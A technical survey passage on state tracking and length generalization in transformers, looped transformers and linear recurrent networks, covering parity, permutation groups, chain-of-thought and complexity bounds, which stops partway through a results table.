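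The same method divides all regular languages into two groups. A language needs no written steps if constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can recognize it. Otherwise, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the input's length. The flip-flop is in the first group, and parity, S3 and S5 are in the second. This result doesn't cover softmax attention, which can compute parity without written steps by averaging. But the languages in the second group are also the ones whose high sensitivity makes solutions without written steps difficult to learn.

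The bound still allows a chain to be shorter by a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity strings of up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th state in the chain. The networks succeeded for k up to about 3. With k = 3, each step combines the previous state with three new bits, which gives only 16 cases to learn.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, prove similar linear bounds for three other tasks, including majority and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. They use a different model of transformers, one that limits how much information attention can carry. In their experiments, the number of tokens that frontier models wrote grew roughly linearly with the input, and the models failed when given smaller token budgets.

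The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. Amiri and colleagues found that chains of meaningless dots helped much less with parity than meaningful chains did, even when the dot chains were much longer than the input. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that if a transformer's chain is replaced with text unrelated to its content, the transformer can do no better than a constant-depth circuit. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it can then only guess on long A5 sequences.

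In the paper's experiments, four-layer transformers with a full chain solved group problems of 8 to 128 elements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. This happened even for groups that have constant-depth shortcuts, so the networks had apparently not learned a usable shortcut alongside the chain. However, an erased chain is also unfamiliar input, which could by itself lower accuracy.

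### A transition table in the last layers

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a GPT-2-style transformer that wrote out its states. They used A5 and two solvable groups, each with 60 elements. Each step combines one of 60 symbols with one of 60 states, and exactly 60 of the 3,600 possible pairs lead to each next state.

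Attention heads copied the current symbol to the position of the previous state. The MLPs in the last layers then raised the score of the correct next state, with 72% of the increase coming from the final MLP. The researchers could assign 90% of that MLP's neurons to a particular state, because each responded mainly to state-symbol pairs that led to that state. Two inputs activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state and almost entirely different ones if they didn't, so the network had learned something very close to the automaton's transition table.

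This table also covered new combinations of symbols. In one experiment, each training sequence used symbols from a single subset of the group, while the test sequences mixed all the symbols. The transformer with written states generalized perfectly, but the LSTM did not. Both networks had the same state labels during training, but only the transformer could read the written states as input, which Zhang and colleagues suspect explains the difference.

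### Chains that fail on longer inputs

A correct transition table does not guarantee length generalization. When Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of up to 20 symbols, its accuracy was 98% at length 21, 53% at 23, 9% at 25 and zero at 30. An LSTM had 100% accuracy at all of these lengths.

The layout of the text probably explains much of the difference from Liu and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues put the whole input before the states, so with n symbols, the network must always look back n places from the latest state to find the next symbol. For an input of 30 symbols, it must look back 30 places, which it never had to do in training. When symbols and states alternate, the latest state and the next symbol are always adjacent. Ebrahimi and colleagues also put the states after the input in the experiment where learning several lengths together took more data than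 learning them separately.

Another solution is to find the symbol by name instead of position. In the experiments of Huang, Wen and colleagues, each instruction names two variables, as in "apply g to the value of x to get y", and the transformer writes the value of each variable in turn. A one-layer transformer trained only on five-step sequences was almost perfect at addition modulo 6 over 160 steps. When the task was to track one object through permutations of five objects, it generalized only to somewhat longer sequences.

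They trace the difference to how sharply attention learns to focus. In addition modulo 6, exactly one number takes the counter from one given state to another. With five objects, 24 different permutations move an object from one given place to another, and in their analysis training then leaves more attention on irrelevant instructions. If these instructions draw a share ε of the attention on a two-step problem, their share at length L is at most about

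L / (L + 1/ε),

leaving out constants. At 160 steps, this gives 14% for ε = 0.001 but 89% for ε = 0.05.

Self-training largely removed this limit. Huang, Wen and colleagues used the model trained on five-step problems to write solutions for ten-step problems, trained it on those solutions, and repeated the process for 20 and 40 steps. The final model was nearly perfect on permutation problems of up to 160 steps, although they had supplied correct answers only for five-step problems.

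### Removing the steps again

Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn a task with the intermediate states written out and then solve it without them. Their tasks were modular counters and S3, with inputs of 15, 20 or 25 symbols. The main experiments used four-layer transformers and measured accuracy only on the final state. Each setting had 30 runs with different random seeds, and a run counted as a success if more than 95% of its final states were correct. Most runs either did well or stayed at chance.

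| Training | States written at test time | Ordinary inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only | Final state | Failed | Failed |
| All states | All states | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| States gradually removed | Final state | Often succeeded | Succeeded much less often |

Gradual removal starts training with all the intermediate states written out and drops the earliest remaining one at each stage. For counters with 25 symbols, each stage lasts 2,000 training steps. The final network answers in a single pass, which networks trained only on the final state never learned to do.

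The shifted inputs contained more large numbers. For parity, 80% of the bits were 1s. For the counter modulo 3, the average sum of 25 symbols rose from 25 to 40, more than three and a half standard deviations above the training average. In the runs that Tsilivis and colleagues traced for the counters modulo 3 and 4, accuracy on such inputs fell further as they removed more states. They suggest that the MLP then has to reduce the sum of many symbols instead of just two, and that it doesn't learn to do this reliably from ordinary sequences, which is again the problem of unseen counts.

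The single-pass network seems to learn a parallel shortcut, although it could in principle repeat the old steps internally, with one state per layer. On a counter modulo 7 with 25 symbols, Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers but about the same number of parameters. Wide, shallow networks succeeded more often than narrow, deep ones, and for some counters even one layer could be enough. This evidence is indirect, since narrow networks with 25 layers may simply be harder to train.

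The order of removal also mattered. On counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, dropping the earliest states first succeeded in about a third of runs, while dropping the latest states first always failed. When the earliest states are dropped first, the network always does the long computation at the same position, just after the input. When the latest are dropped first, that position moves at every stage, and Tsilivis and colleagues think the MLP has trouble adapting to the change.

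### Why counters of prime order are harder

Tsilivis and colleagues tried gradual removal on every counter from modulo 3 to modulo 17. It succeeded noticeably less often when the modulus was prime. Counters modulo 11 and 13, for example, were harder than those modulo 14, 15 and 16, despite having fewer states. Widening the MLP from 256 to 2,048 units helped overall but did not remove the difference.

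One possible reason is that some counters split into smaller ones. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 together identify any number from 0 to 14. A network can therefore add modulo 15 using two small counters. For instance, 7 has remainders 1 and 2, and 11 has remainders 2 and 1. Adding the remainders for each modulus gives 0 modulo 3 and 3 modulo 5, which together identify 3. This matches the direct calculation, since 7 + 11 = 18, which is 3 modulo 15.

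Tsilivis and colleagues use this to build a transformer with on the order of log T layers. Its MLP width is proportional to the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors, which is 3 + 5 = 8 for modulus 15 and 11 for modulus 11. The general scan would need a width proportional to the square of the number of states, which is 225 for 15 states. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that counters with smaller representations need fewer examples.

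The counter modulo 16 does not fit this explanation. Its only prime-power factor is 16 itself, so the construction needs more width for it than for 11 or 13, yet it was easier to learn. In Krohn–Rhodes theory, a counter modulo 16 splits into four parity automata with carries, but a counter of prime order cannot be split further. This difference might explain the results better, but nobody has tested whether the trained networks use either decomposition.

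### A proof for parity

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that gradual removal works in a simplified case. The task is to compute the parity of k bits at unknown positions in a string of d bits. Learning this directly is computationally hard for any method that relies on statistical averages over the data. Their one-layer transformer has no softmax and computes each output as

σ(Σ w_j a_j),

where the a_j are the tokens so far, the w_j are the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a fixed zigzag function equal to 0 at even integers and 1 at odd ones.

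Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4. The chain is x_1, then the parity of x_1 and x_3, then the parity of all three bits. In the first phase, the network learns to write this chain. The second phase removes the first written value, so the network must compute the parity of x_1 and x_3 directly. It already attends to x_1 and only has to find x_3. The third phase adds x_4 in the same way, and the final output is σ(x_1 + x_3 + x_4). The network has to find only one new bit in each phase, so the total training time is polynomial in d.

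The theorem guarantees a correct answer on every input, but the trained transformers in the experiments failed on shifted ones. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fixed MLP in the proof. Its zigzag gives the right parity for every count from the start, including counts that never occur in the data, whereas the MLP in the experiments had to learn this operation too. The proof therefore explains how removing steps can help a network find the relevant inputs, but it doesn't cover learning to compute parity from the count, which is what makes real shortcuts fragile.

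### What the written steps cost

Writing out states gives up the speed of a shortcut at test time, when 1,000 states need 1,000 passes, one after another. Training can still process all positions at once because the correct states are already in the text. Tsilivis and colleagues found a partial compromise by training one network on chains of many lengths, with a token in the prompt that sets the length of the answer. The network could answer directly or write the full chain, and the full chain was more accurate on shifted inputs.

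Small error rates at each step also add up over a long chain, as they do over many flip-flop lookups. A flip-flop recovers from a mistake at the next write. But in a group automaton, the same input always takes different states to different next states, so one mistake makes the following states wrong too, unless another mistake happens to correct it.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the previous state in the chain with a wrong one, the network predicted the correct next state only 1.7% of the time. Errors further back had almost no effect, as we would expect from a network that uses only the latest state. Training on chains with such errors raised its accuracy to 89.6%. To predict correctly after a wrong state, the network must recover the true state from somewhere other than the written token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it uses its internal vectors from the previous step.

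Finally, someone has to supply the intermediate states for training, because ordinary text rarely contains them. Self-training reduces the need for long examples, but it still needs correct short ones to start from. It also works only if the model already solves most problems at the next length.

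## Does looping the layers restore robustness?

Recurrence inside the network gives a transformer more sequential steps, as a chain of thought does, but without extra tokens. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, recurrent transformers tracked parity and permutations on sequences up to 16 times as long as those in training, while ordinary transformers did no better than chance at those lengths. Recurrence alone did not guarantee this result, which also depended heavily on the training targets and on how the input represented each operation.

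### Looping over depth or over tokens

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers to the whole sequence several times. Each loop updates all positions in parallel, so the depth depends on the number of loops. Token feedback instead processes tokens in order, feeding the network's final vector at one token into its computation at the next, much as an RNN does with its hidden vector.

The table compares the cost of reading 256 symbols. A layer evaluation means one layer processing one position.

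| Network | Layers that run one after another | Layer evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 8 layers | 8 | 2,048 |
| Two-layer block, 8 loops | 16 | 4,096 |
| Two-layer block, 256 loops | 512 | 131,072 |
| Token feedback, 4 parallel and 4 recurrent layers | 1,028 | 2,048 |

Running one loop per symbol multiplies the arithmetic, while token feedback adds almost no arithmetic but makes the hardware process one position at a time. In a small test by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, training steps ran more than four times as fast without the feedback. Feedback removes parallelism in training and in reading the prompt, but not in generating text, because every transformer generates one token at a time anyway.

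Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that a network cannot avoid this drawback if it is to track state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule. A fixed number of loops only makes the stack of layers taller. If each state depends on the previous one, it still has to appear in a higher layer than that one, so a long enough input uses up the layers. A scan uses the layers more efficiently but still needs more loops for longer inputs. As compromises, Mozer and colleagues suggest updating the recurrent state once per group of tokens, or pretraining an ordinary transformer in parallel and adding recurrence later.

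### Matching the number of loops to the input

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced looping to combine a transformer's parallel processing with an RNN's reuse of a single rule. In one version, a learned halting rule stops each position separately, and later loops copy that position's vector forward unchanged. On a set of question-answering tasks, the average number of loops rose from 2.3 for questions that needed one fact to 3.8 for questions that needed three.

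Learned halting does not reliably extend to harder problems. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested a Universal Transformer on deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. The number of loops barely increased on problems that needed more steps, and accuracy fell to chance on those that needed eight or more.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, instead set the number of loops according to the input's length. For parity, they used n loops for n bits. A network can compute parity this way by keeping a running answer at the end of the input. Each loop shifts the bits one place to the right and flips the answer if the bit that arrives there is 1. On 1011, the answer starts at 0 and becomes 1, 0, 0 and then 1.

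Training supplied only the final answer and the number of loops. The network had to produce the answer after seven loops for a seven-bit string and after eight for an eight-bit string, which favours a block that does the same useful work in every loop. After training on strings of up to 20 bits, the network was almost perfect on strings of more than 40.

The network also has to stop after the right number of loops. On addition, copying and two other tasks, but not on parity, the output stayed stable for some time after the network had finished. Fan and colleagues could still find a good stopping point by running extra loops and choosing the loop with the most confident outputs across the test set. This worked less well for a single parity string.

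### Passing each state to the next token

Zhang, Feng and colleagues built their Recurrent Looped Transformer from eight layers. The lower layers form an encoder, which processes all tokens in parallel, and the upper layers form a decoder, which processes them in order. At each token, a learned gate mixes the encoder's output with the decoder's final vector from the previous token. The team tested five ways of splitting the layers between encoder and decoder against an ordinary eight-layer transformer, using three random seeds for each.

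After training on parity strings of at most 40 bits, two of the five versions scored 100% at 256 bits in every run, while the ordinary transformer scored at chance. The S5 task used only 11 of the 120 permutations as symbols: the ten swaps of two objects and the permutation that changes nothing. Training sequences had 32 symbols. At eight times that length, the version with four decoder layers got the final ordering right 97.3% of the time, while the transformer scored 0.85%, close to the chance rate of 0.83%. At 16 times the training length, the four-layer version's accuracy was 55.7% and varied widely between runs.

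A single decoder layer was enough for parity, but its accuracy on S5 had fallen to chance by 256 symbols. When the network updated its feedback only once every four tokens, accuracy at length 64 was still 99% on parity but fell from 100% to 19.6% on S5. Between updates, the network has to combine up to four symbols in parallel. The difference is probably because there are only 16 possible sequences of four bits, but 11^4, or 14,641, possible sequences of four S5 symbols.

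With all 120 permutations as symbols, every version stayed near chance, though not necessarily because the network lacks depth. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how long small looped transformers took to learn to multiply two group elements. The transformers needed about 500 training steps for S4 and 4,000 for A5, but did not learn S5 in 40,000. A5 and S5 are equally hard in circuit theory, but the multiplication table has 3,600 entries for A5 and 14,400 for S5. A larger network learned S5 in all ten runs when training covered pairs thoroughly before longer sequences. The obstacle was therefore learning the table, and the Recurrent Looped Transformer may have had the same problem, since it trained on S5 for only 2,000 steps.

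### Giving each loop a defined step

*PAR* (Progress-Aligned Recurrence; Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives every loop its own target, because a final answer does not specify what the network should have computed partway through its loops. For a problem with d moves, the output after loop k must match z_k, the state after the first k moves, until k reaches d.

They started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with 24 layers, and looped the middle eight. A problem with 512 moves then passes through more than 4,000 layers. Small changes in the size of the hidden vectors can build up over so many loops, so the method rescales each vector s_k after every loop:

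s_k ← s_k · rms(s_1) / rms(s_k).

Here rms is the root mean square of the vector's entries, a measure of its size, so every vector keeps the size it had after the first loop.

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They trained models on at most 16 moves of objects between five boxes, then asked for the contents of one box after 256 moves. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

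| Target during training | Rescaling | Accuracy at 256 moves (each run) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer after every loop | Yes | 21%, 21% |
| Final answer after the last loop | Yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| State after k moves at loop k | No | 20% |
| State after k moves at loop k | Yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |

On the same swap-based S5 task that Zhang, Feng and colleagues used, the method averaged 95.5% at 512 moves after training on at most 32. This is much better than the Recurrent Looped Transformer's 55.7%, but the comparison is uneven because that model had fewer than 30 million parameters and no pretraining, while Qwen2.5-0.5B is pretrained and has about half a billion. Pretraining alone does not explain the result, though, since a version of Qwen that wrote out its states scored 100% at 32 moves but only 35.6% at 64.

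Like training on written states, this method requires the state after every move. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that uses only final answers. The first k moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so the network's own answer to that problem can serve as the target for loop k. This version reached 85% in the test with 256 moves. On swap-based S5, it failed at 512 moves until the researchers briefly trained it with stretched position numbers. The best run then reached 99.7%.

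Both versions depend on splitting the task into a sequence of moves. Finding a path in a graph has no single correct state after k steps, and the method worked on it only up to 2.6 times the training length. With larger language models, the results varied between runs. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the best run scored 100% at 256 moves, but the average over three runs was 80.7%.

### How the input represents an operation

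The Qwen experiments used a pretrained model that could already parse its prompts. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* trained looped transformers from scratch on sequences of two to ten swaps among five objects. Each network looped once per swap and was supervised only on the final arrangement. The swaps appeared either as single tokens or as short sentences of several tokens. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a network with a one-layer block got the whole arrangement right.

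| Form of each swap | Position encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence | Absolute | 100 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Single token | None | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Single token | Absolute | 100 | 18.0 | 0 |

When the input is sentences, the network has to work out which words belong to the same swap before it can apply the swap. Position encodings help, but absolute encodings tie the solution to positions seen in training. Encodings that repeat every two swaps avoid unfamiliar positions, and they gave the best average results in a network with a six-layer block. Encodings that repeat every five swaps made the same network much worse, and the paper does not explain why.

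The best network, with a wider four-layer block, scored 99.4% on 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% on 20 to 40. An ordinary 12-layer transformer of the same width scored 38.1% and 0% on the same ranges. Every network scored close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps. In a network with a two-layer block, running 25% more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the loops raised it only to 24.4%. Accuracy on longer sequences hardly changed.

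### Where a looped transformer keeps its state

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines the internals of looped transformers trained only on final answers. In the main task, the input names a starting item and a list of relations to follow, such as "go from this item to its partner under relation 7". This amounts to simulating an automaton whose states are items and whose symbols are relations. Training inputs were up to 12 tokens long.

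Two looped designs trained on the same task learned to store the state in different places. One, based on the work of Fan and colleagues, ran as many loops as there were input tokens and received the input again at every loop. It kept the current item at a fixed position at the end of the sequence, and its attention moved along the relations, one per loop. The other design received the input only once and was trained with varying numbers of loops. It stored each item at the position of the relation that led to it, so each loop moved the computation one or two positions along the sequence.

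In both designs, a vector could contain the right information in a form that the next loop couldn't use. In the second design, a probe could still read an item correctly 96.9% of the time after several more loops had processed its vector. But when Liang and colleagues copied that vector to the place where the network was about to apply a relation, the average probability of the correct next item was 0.04, compared with 0.65 for a newly computed vector. Adding one fixed direction to the old vector raised the probability to 0.70, so that direction seems to mark whether an item is ready for the next step.

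Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, 2026) found a related problem using randomly generated Mealy machines, which are finite automata that also output a symbol at every step. Each input contained the machine's transition table followed by up to 32 symbols, so the network had to apply a rule given in the input rather than one stored in its weights.

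Position k first gave the correct state and output at loop k. To test whether later positions used this result, Zhou and colleagues replaced the vector at position 8 after loop 8 with the vector from another input. The remaining 24 positions then followed the states that the machine would have passed through from the replacement state. This happened in all ten networks and in all 237 cases where the replacement should have changed the result, which is very strong evidence of step-by-step computation.

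However, the answers did not last through further loops. Networks that had learned to answer after loop 32 were 100% correct at that loop, 61% one loop later, and 22% at loop 64. Training had never required them to keep an answer. When networks were instead trained to output the state at one random position per example after the final loop, early positions had to keep their answers while later ones caught up, and accuracy at loop 64 rose to 99.8%.

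Even these networks needed to keep updating a position's vector after it reached the right answer. Freezing each position at the loop where it first became correct cut final accuracy from 100% to 4.1%, while freezing it two loops later gave 99.8%. This matters for the halting rule in Universal Transformers, since a position that stops as soon as it has the right answer may stop too early for the positions that depend on it.

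### Why errors accumulate

Small error rates add up over many loops, as they do over a long chain of thought. Liang and colleagues found that reliability also declined as inputs got longer, so accuracy can fall faster than it would at a constant error rate.

In the design with a fixed storage position, much of this decline came from the stored state. On inputs of 30 tokens, the network applied the 12th to 19th relations with an average accuracy of 5.5%. When the researchers replaced the stored vector with the one from the same loop on a 20-token version of the input, accuracy on the next step rose to 83.6%. The relations and their vectors were unchanged.

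Writing the state as a token maps it to one of a few fixed embeddings at every step, which removes small errors in the hidden vector. Looped networks have no such built-in correction. Liang and colleagues saw little recovery after a mistake, and in most networks that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested, a corrupted state stayed corrupted. One network trained on A5 repaired damaged states within a loop, so training can produce self-correction, though this seems rare.

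### A step-by-step algorithm or a repeated shortcut?

Training a looped transformer can produce a shortcut, a step-by-step computation, or a mixture of the two. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by recording the loop after which each answer stopped changing. As inputs get longer, this loop number stays constant in a constant-depth shortcut, grows logarithmically in a scan, and grows in proportion to input length in a step-by-step computation.

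On S4 and A5, every network that learned the task showed proportional growth, but the number of symbols handled per loop depended on how many loops training allowed. The networks in the table trained on S4 sequences of up to 32 symbols. For the test on 64 symbols, the researchers allowed 2.5 times the usual number of loops.

| Loops for n symbols in training | Symbols handled per loop | Positions solved at length 64 |
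|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 55% |
| n | 1.0 | 98% |
| n/2 | 2.0 | 19% |
| n/4 | 4.0 | 0% |

A network that handles four permutations per loop works in parallel within each loop and sequentially across loops. It effectively repeats a small shortcut, which did not generalize to longer sequences in this experiment. Each row covers only two to four runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

None of these S4 and A5 networks learned a scan, although a looped transformer can represent one. Even when training allowed only about log₂ n + 3 loops, the S4 networks moved along the sequence, handling about two symbols per loop, and ran out of loops on longer inputs. At length 32, their accuracy rose from 69% with eight loops to 97% with 16, but fell to 78% with 48. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found scan-like patterns in ordinary transformers trained on permutations. Reusing the same weights in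 every loop seems to favour step-by-step solutions.

Looping the layers does not make solutions easy to find or perfectly general. Only eight of 22 runs learned A5 from scratch. When trained on parity with 32-bit strings, two of four runs were still at least 96% accurate at 128 bits, but none got any 256-bit string entirely right.

On some tasks, a looped network can also give correct answers without the correct intermediate states. In one task from Liang and colleagues, each symbol x changes the state s to s·x + 1 modulo M. If M is 50 and the last two symbols are 10 and 5, the state becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which is 6 modulo 50 whatever s was. The network can therefore ignore everything before those two symbols. With M = 50, the design with a fixed storage position generalized to longer inputs, although probes could barely detect most of the earlier states.

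When M is prime, multiplying by any number other than 0 keeps different states distinct, so the network cannot discard earlier information in this way. The same design generalized for all five composite values of M in the experiment and for the prime 11, but failed for the primes 19 and 29. So good length generalization is weaker evidence of a step-by-step algorithm when a task's inputs often make earlier ones irrelevant, as every write does in the flip-flop.

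A network may also keep a shortcut it has already learned. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to track up to 16 permutations from A5 in a single pass, then retrained it with a separate target for each loop. It kept the single-pass solution and worked only up to about 1.4 times the training length, while models without this earlier training worked up to 16 times that length. The plan to pretrain in parallel and add recurrence later could run into the same problem, although ordinary pretraining did not cause it here.

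Building the algorithm into the looped block avoids much of this uncertainty. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes a looped transformer that simplifies one level of a nested Boolean expression per loop. It has only 280 trainable parameters and was trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep, yet it evaluates expressions of any length and depth exactly. But its designers had to know in advance what each loop should compute.

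## How do recurrent hybrids and frontier language models perform?

An LSTM tracks a state reliably but slowly, because it must finish each update before starting the next. Linear recurrent networks avoid most of this delay, and several recent language models combine them with attention. Small networks of this kind, when trained on state tracking, usually generalize to longer inputs far better than transformers do. Large pretrained models do worse. In a November 2026 benchmark, four frontier models failed on the harder tasks when inputs were long, although three of the four solved most such problems in a later test when they could run code.

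### Recurrence that runs in parallel

A linear recurrent network updates its state H by

H_t = A_t H_{t−1} + B_t,

where A_t and B_t are matrices that depend on the current symbol but not on the state. Two updates in a row give

H_2 = (A_2 A_1) H_0 + (A_2 B_1 + B_2),

which has the same form as one update. Hardware can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, using the same scan that gives transformers their logarithmic-depth shortcut. An LSTM applies a nonlinear function at every step, so its updates don't merge like this.

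What such a network can track depends on the matrices A_t. Two early designs restrict these matrices. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and Mamba uses diagonal matrices, which scale each entry of the state separately. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues proved that these restrictions keep both designs within TC0. TC0 circuits can compute the matrix products involved, which are powers of one matrix for S4 and entry-by-entry products of numbers for Mamba. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers cannot track S5, even though the networks look recurrent.

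In their experiments on the group A5, the state-space models S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew, as transformers did. The same happened on a solvable group that also has 60 elements. When the researchers let the whole transition matrix depend on the input, a single layer learned both tasks. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, later proved that a single layer with a diagonal transition matrix and finite precision cannot track any group in which the order of multiplication matters, even if the matrix has complex entries.

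### How Gated DeltaNet flips a state

Gated DeltaNet (GDN) uses matrices that are not diagonal but still cheap to apply. Its state is a memory matrix S, which it updates by

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ.

Here k_t is a key of length 1, v_t is the value to store, and I is the identity matrix. If β_t is 1, the update replaces whatever the memory holds under that key with v_t. If β_t is 0, it erases and writes nothing, so one layer can act as a flip-flop. The gate α_t, between 0 and 1, lets the whole memory fade. The examples below set it to 1.

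The matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies the part of the memory along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches particular directions, are 1 and 1 − β. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) lets β go up to 2, which allows an eigenvalue of −1.

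If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two entries of a vector. With the same k and β = 1, both rows are (½, ½), so it replaces both entries with their average and loses the information about which was which.

A recurrent network can track parity with a single number h. Reading a 0 leaves h unchanged, and reading a 1 replaces it with 1 − h, which switches h between 0 and 1. This second update multiplies h by −1 and adds 1. If the multiplier could not be negative, a long run of 1s would push h steadily in one direction or towards a limit, and at finite precision the network eventually could not distinguish odd counts from even ones. Grazzi and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear recurrent networks with any fixed number of layers.

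Their experiments supported this. They trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols, tested them on strings of 40 to 256, and scaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. In the best of three runs, allowing negative eigenvalues raised the parity score from 0 to 1 for Mamba and from 0.02 to 1 for DeltaNet, an ungated version of GDN. A transformer scored 0.02. On modular arithmetic without brackets, DeltaNet rose from 0.31 to 0.97, but Mamba only rose from 0.10 to 0.24. Counting modulo 3 requires something like a rotation, which two reflections combined can produce but real diagonal matrices cannot.

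S5 remained difficult. A one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range learned it when the inputs were only swaps, because each swap is one reflection. But a permutation that moves all five objects can take four swaps, and with all 120 permutations as inputs, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. When the researchers spread each permutation over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet worked well up to about 50 permutations.

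More recent designs have the same difficulty. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports accuracy on sequences of 512 permutations, in per cent:

| Network | S3 | S4 | A5 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, original range | 18.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended range | 45.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, extended range | 74.2 | 28.6 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

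The extended range clearly helps, but no network in the table comes close to tracking S5 at this length.

### Rounding can flip a state too

The theorem on parity assumes that the network multiplies exactly. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, by Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, gives a counterexample for arithmetic that rounds. In it, the network stores every number as a multiple of 1/25. With β = 1 and k = (−3, 4)/5, the update matrix has rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25 and has no negative eigenvalue.

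The state starts at the vector (9, 8), in units of 1/25. The first new entry is 16·9/25 + 12·8/25 = 5.76 + 3.84, and rounding each product to a whole number gives 6 + 4 = 10. The second entry is 4.32 + 2.88, which rounds to 4 + 3 = 7. Applying the same matrix to (10, 7) gives (9, 8) again. In exact arithmetic, the first update would give (9.6, 7.2) and later ones would change nothing. Rounding instead makes the state alternate forever between two points on either side of that value.

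This construction recognizes whether a run of identical symbols has even length, and setting β to 0 for every 0 in the input would extend it to parity. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that diagonal networks with non-negative multipliers can compute parity in 4-bit unsigned integers but not in floating point. These integers wrap around at 16, so 15 behaves like −1. The rounding trick is still an unlikely result of training, because it depends on exact choices of key and starting state.

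### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

A recurrent layer has a memory of fixed size, so it struggles to look up one item in a long list, which attention does easily. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a task that needs both lookup and state tracking. The input gives a list of bits and five variables that point to places in the list, then swaps the variables' values many times. The network must output the bit that the first variable now points to. It can use GDN layers to track the swaps and attention to look up the bit. The researchers prove that neither kind of layer can solve the task alone, though the proof for attention assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

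In their small-scale training experiments, the hybrid stayed almost perfectly accurate as the task grew, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, where guessing gives 50%. The training text included intermediate checks of the variables' values, so the networks did not have to learn from final answers alone. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues found the same difference between transformers and suitable linear recurrent networks on code that printed parts of the state as it ran.

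Merrill, Li and colleagues also trained a full language model, Olmo Hybrid 7B, with three GDN layers for every attention layer. It closely matches the transformer Olmo 3 7B in size and training data, so the pair is useful for comparing architectures. Olmo Hybrid allows negative eigenvalues, but they note that the hybrids Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not.

### Four tasks from one source

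Most of these tests use permutations. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal built StateBench to compare networks on all four levels of their hierarchy: r-trivial, aperiodic, solvable and general. Each problem has 2 to 16 variables, plus a temporary one, and 8 to 64,000 assignments. The general version mixes swaps with assignments of new constants. The other three versions come from the same problem, so they keep the same variables and assignment positions.

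For example, let a = 8, b = 11 and t = 81, and swap a and b using t. If increments work modulo 100, the four versions are:

| General | Solvable | Aperiodic | R-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| t ← a | t ← t + 27 | t ← 8 | t ← 81 |
| a ← b | a ← a + 3 | a ← 11 | a ← 8 |
| b ← t | b ← b + 97 | b ← 8 | b ← 11 |

The first three versions all end with a = 11, b = 8 and t = 8. In the r-trivial version, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value, so the values never change.

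The levels also differ in sensitivity, which the researchers measured as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. Median sensitivity was 0.08 for the two easier levels, 0.76 for solvable problems and 0.75 for general ones. Samples of real Python code had peaks at both very low and very high sensitivity, which suggests that the harder levels matter for understanding programs.

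### Training directly on StateBench

The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000. Each test had five possible final states, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Network | Three easier levels | General level |
|---|---|---|
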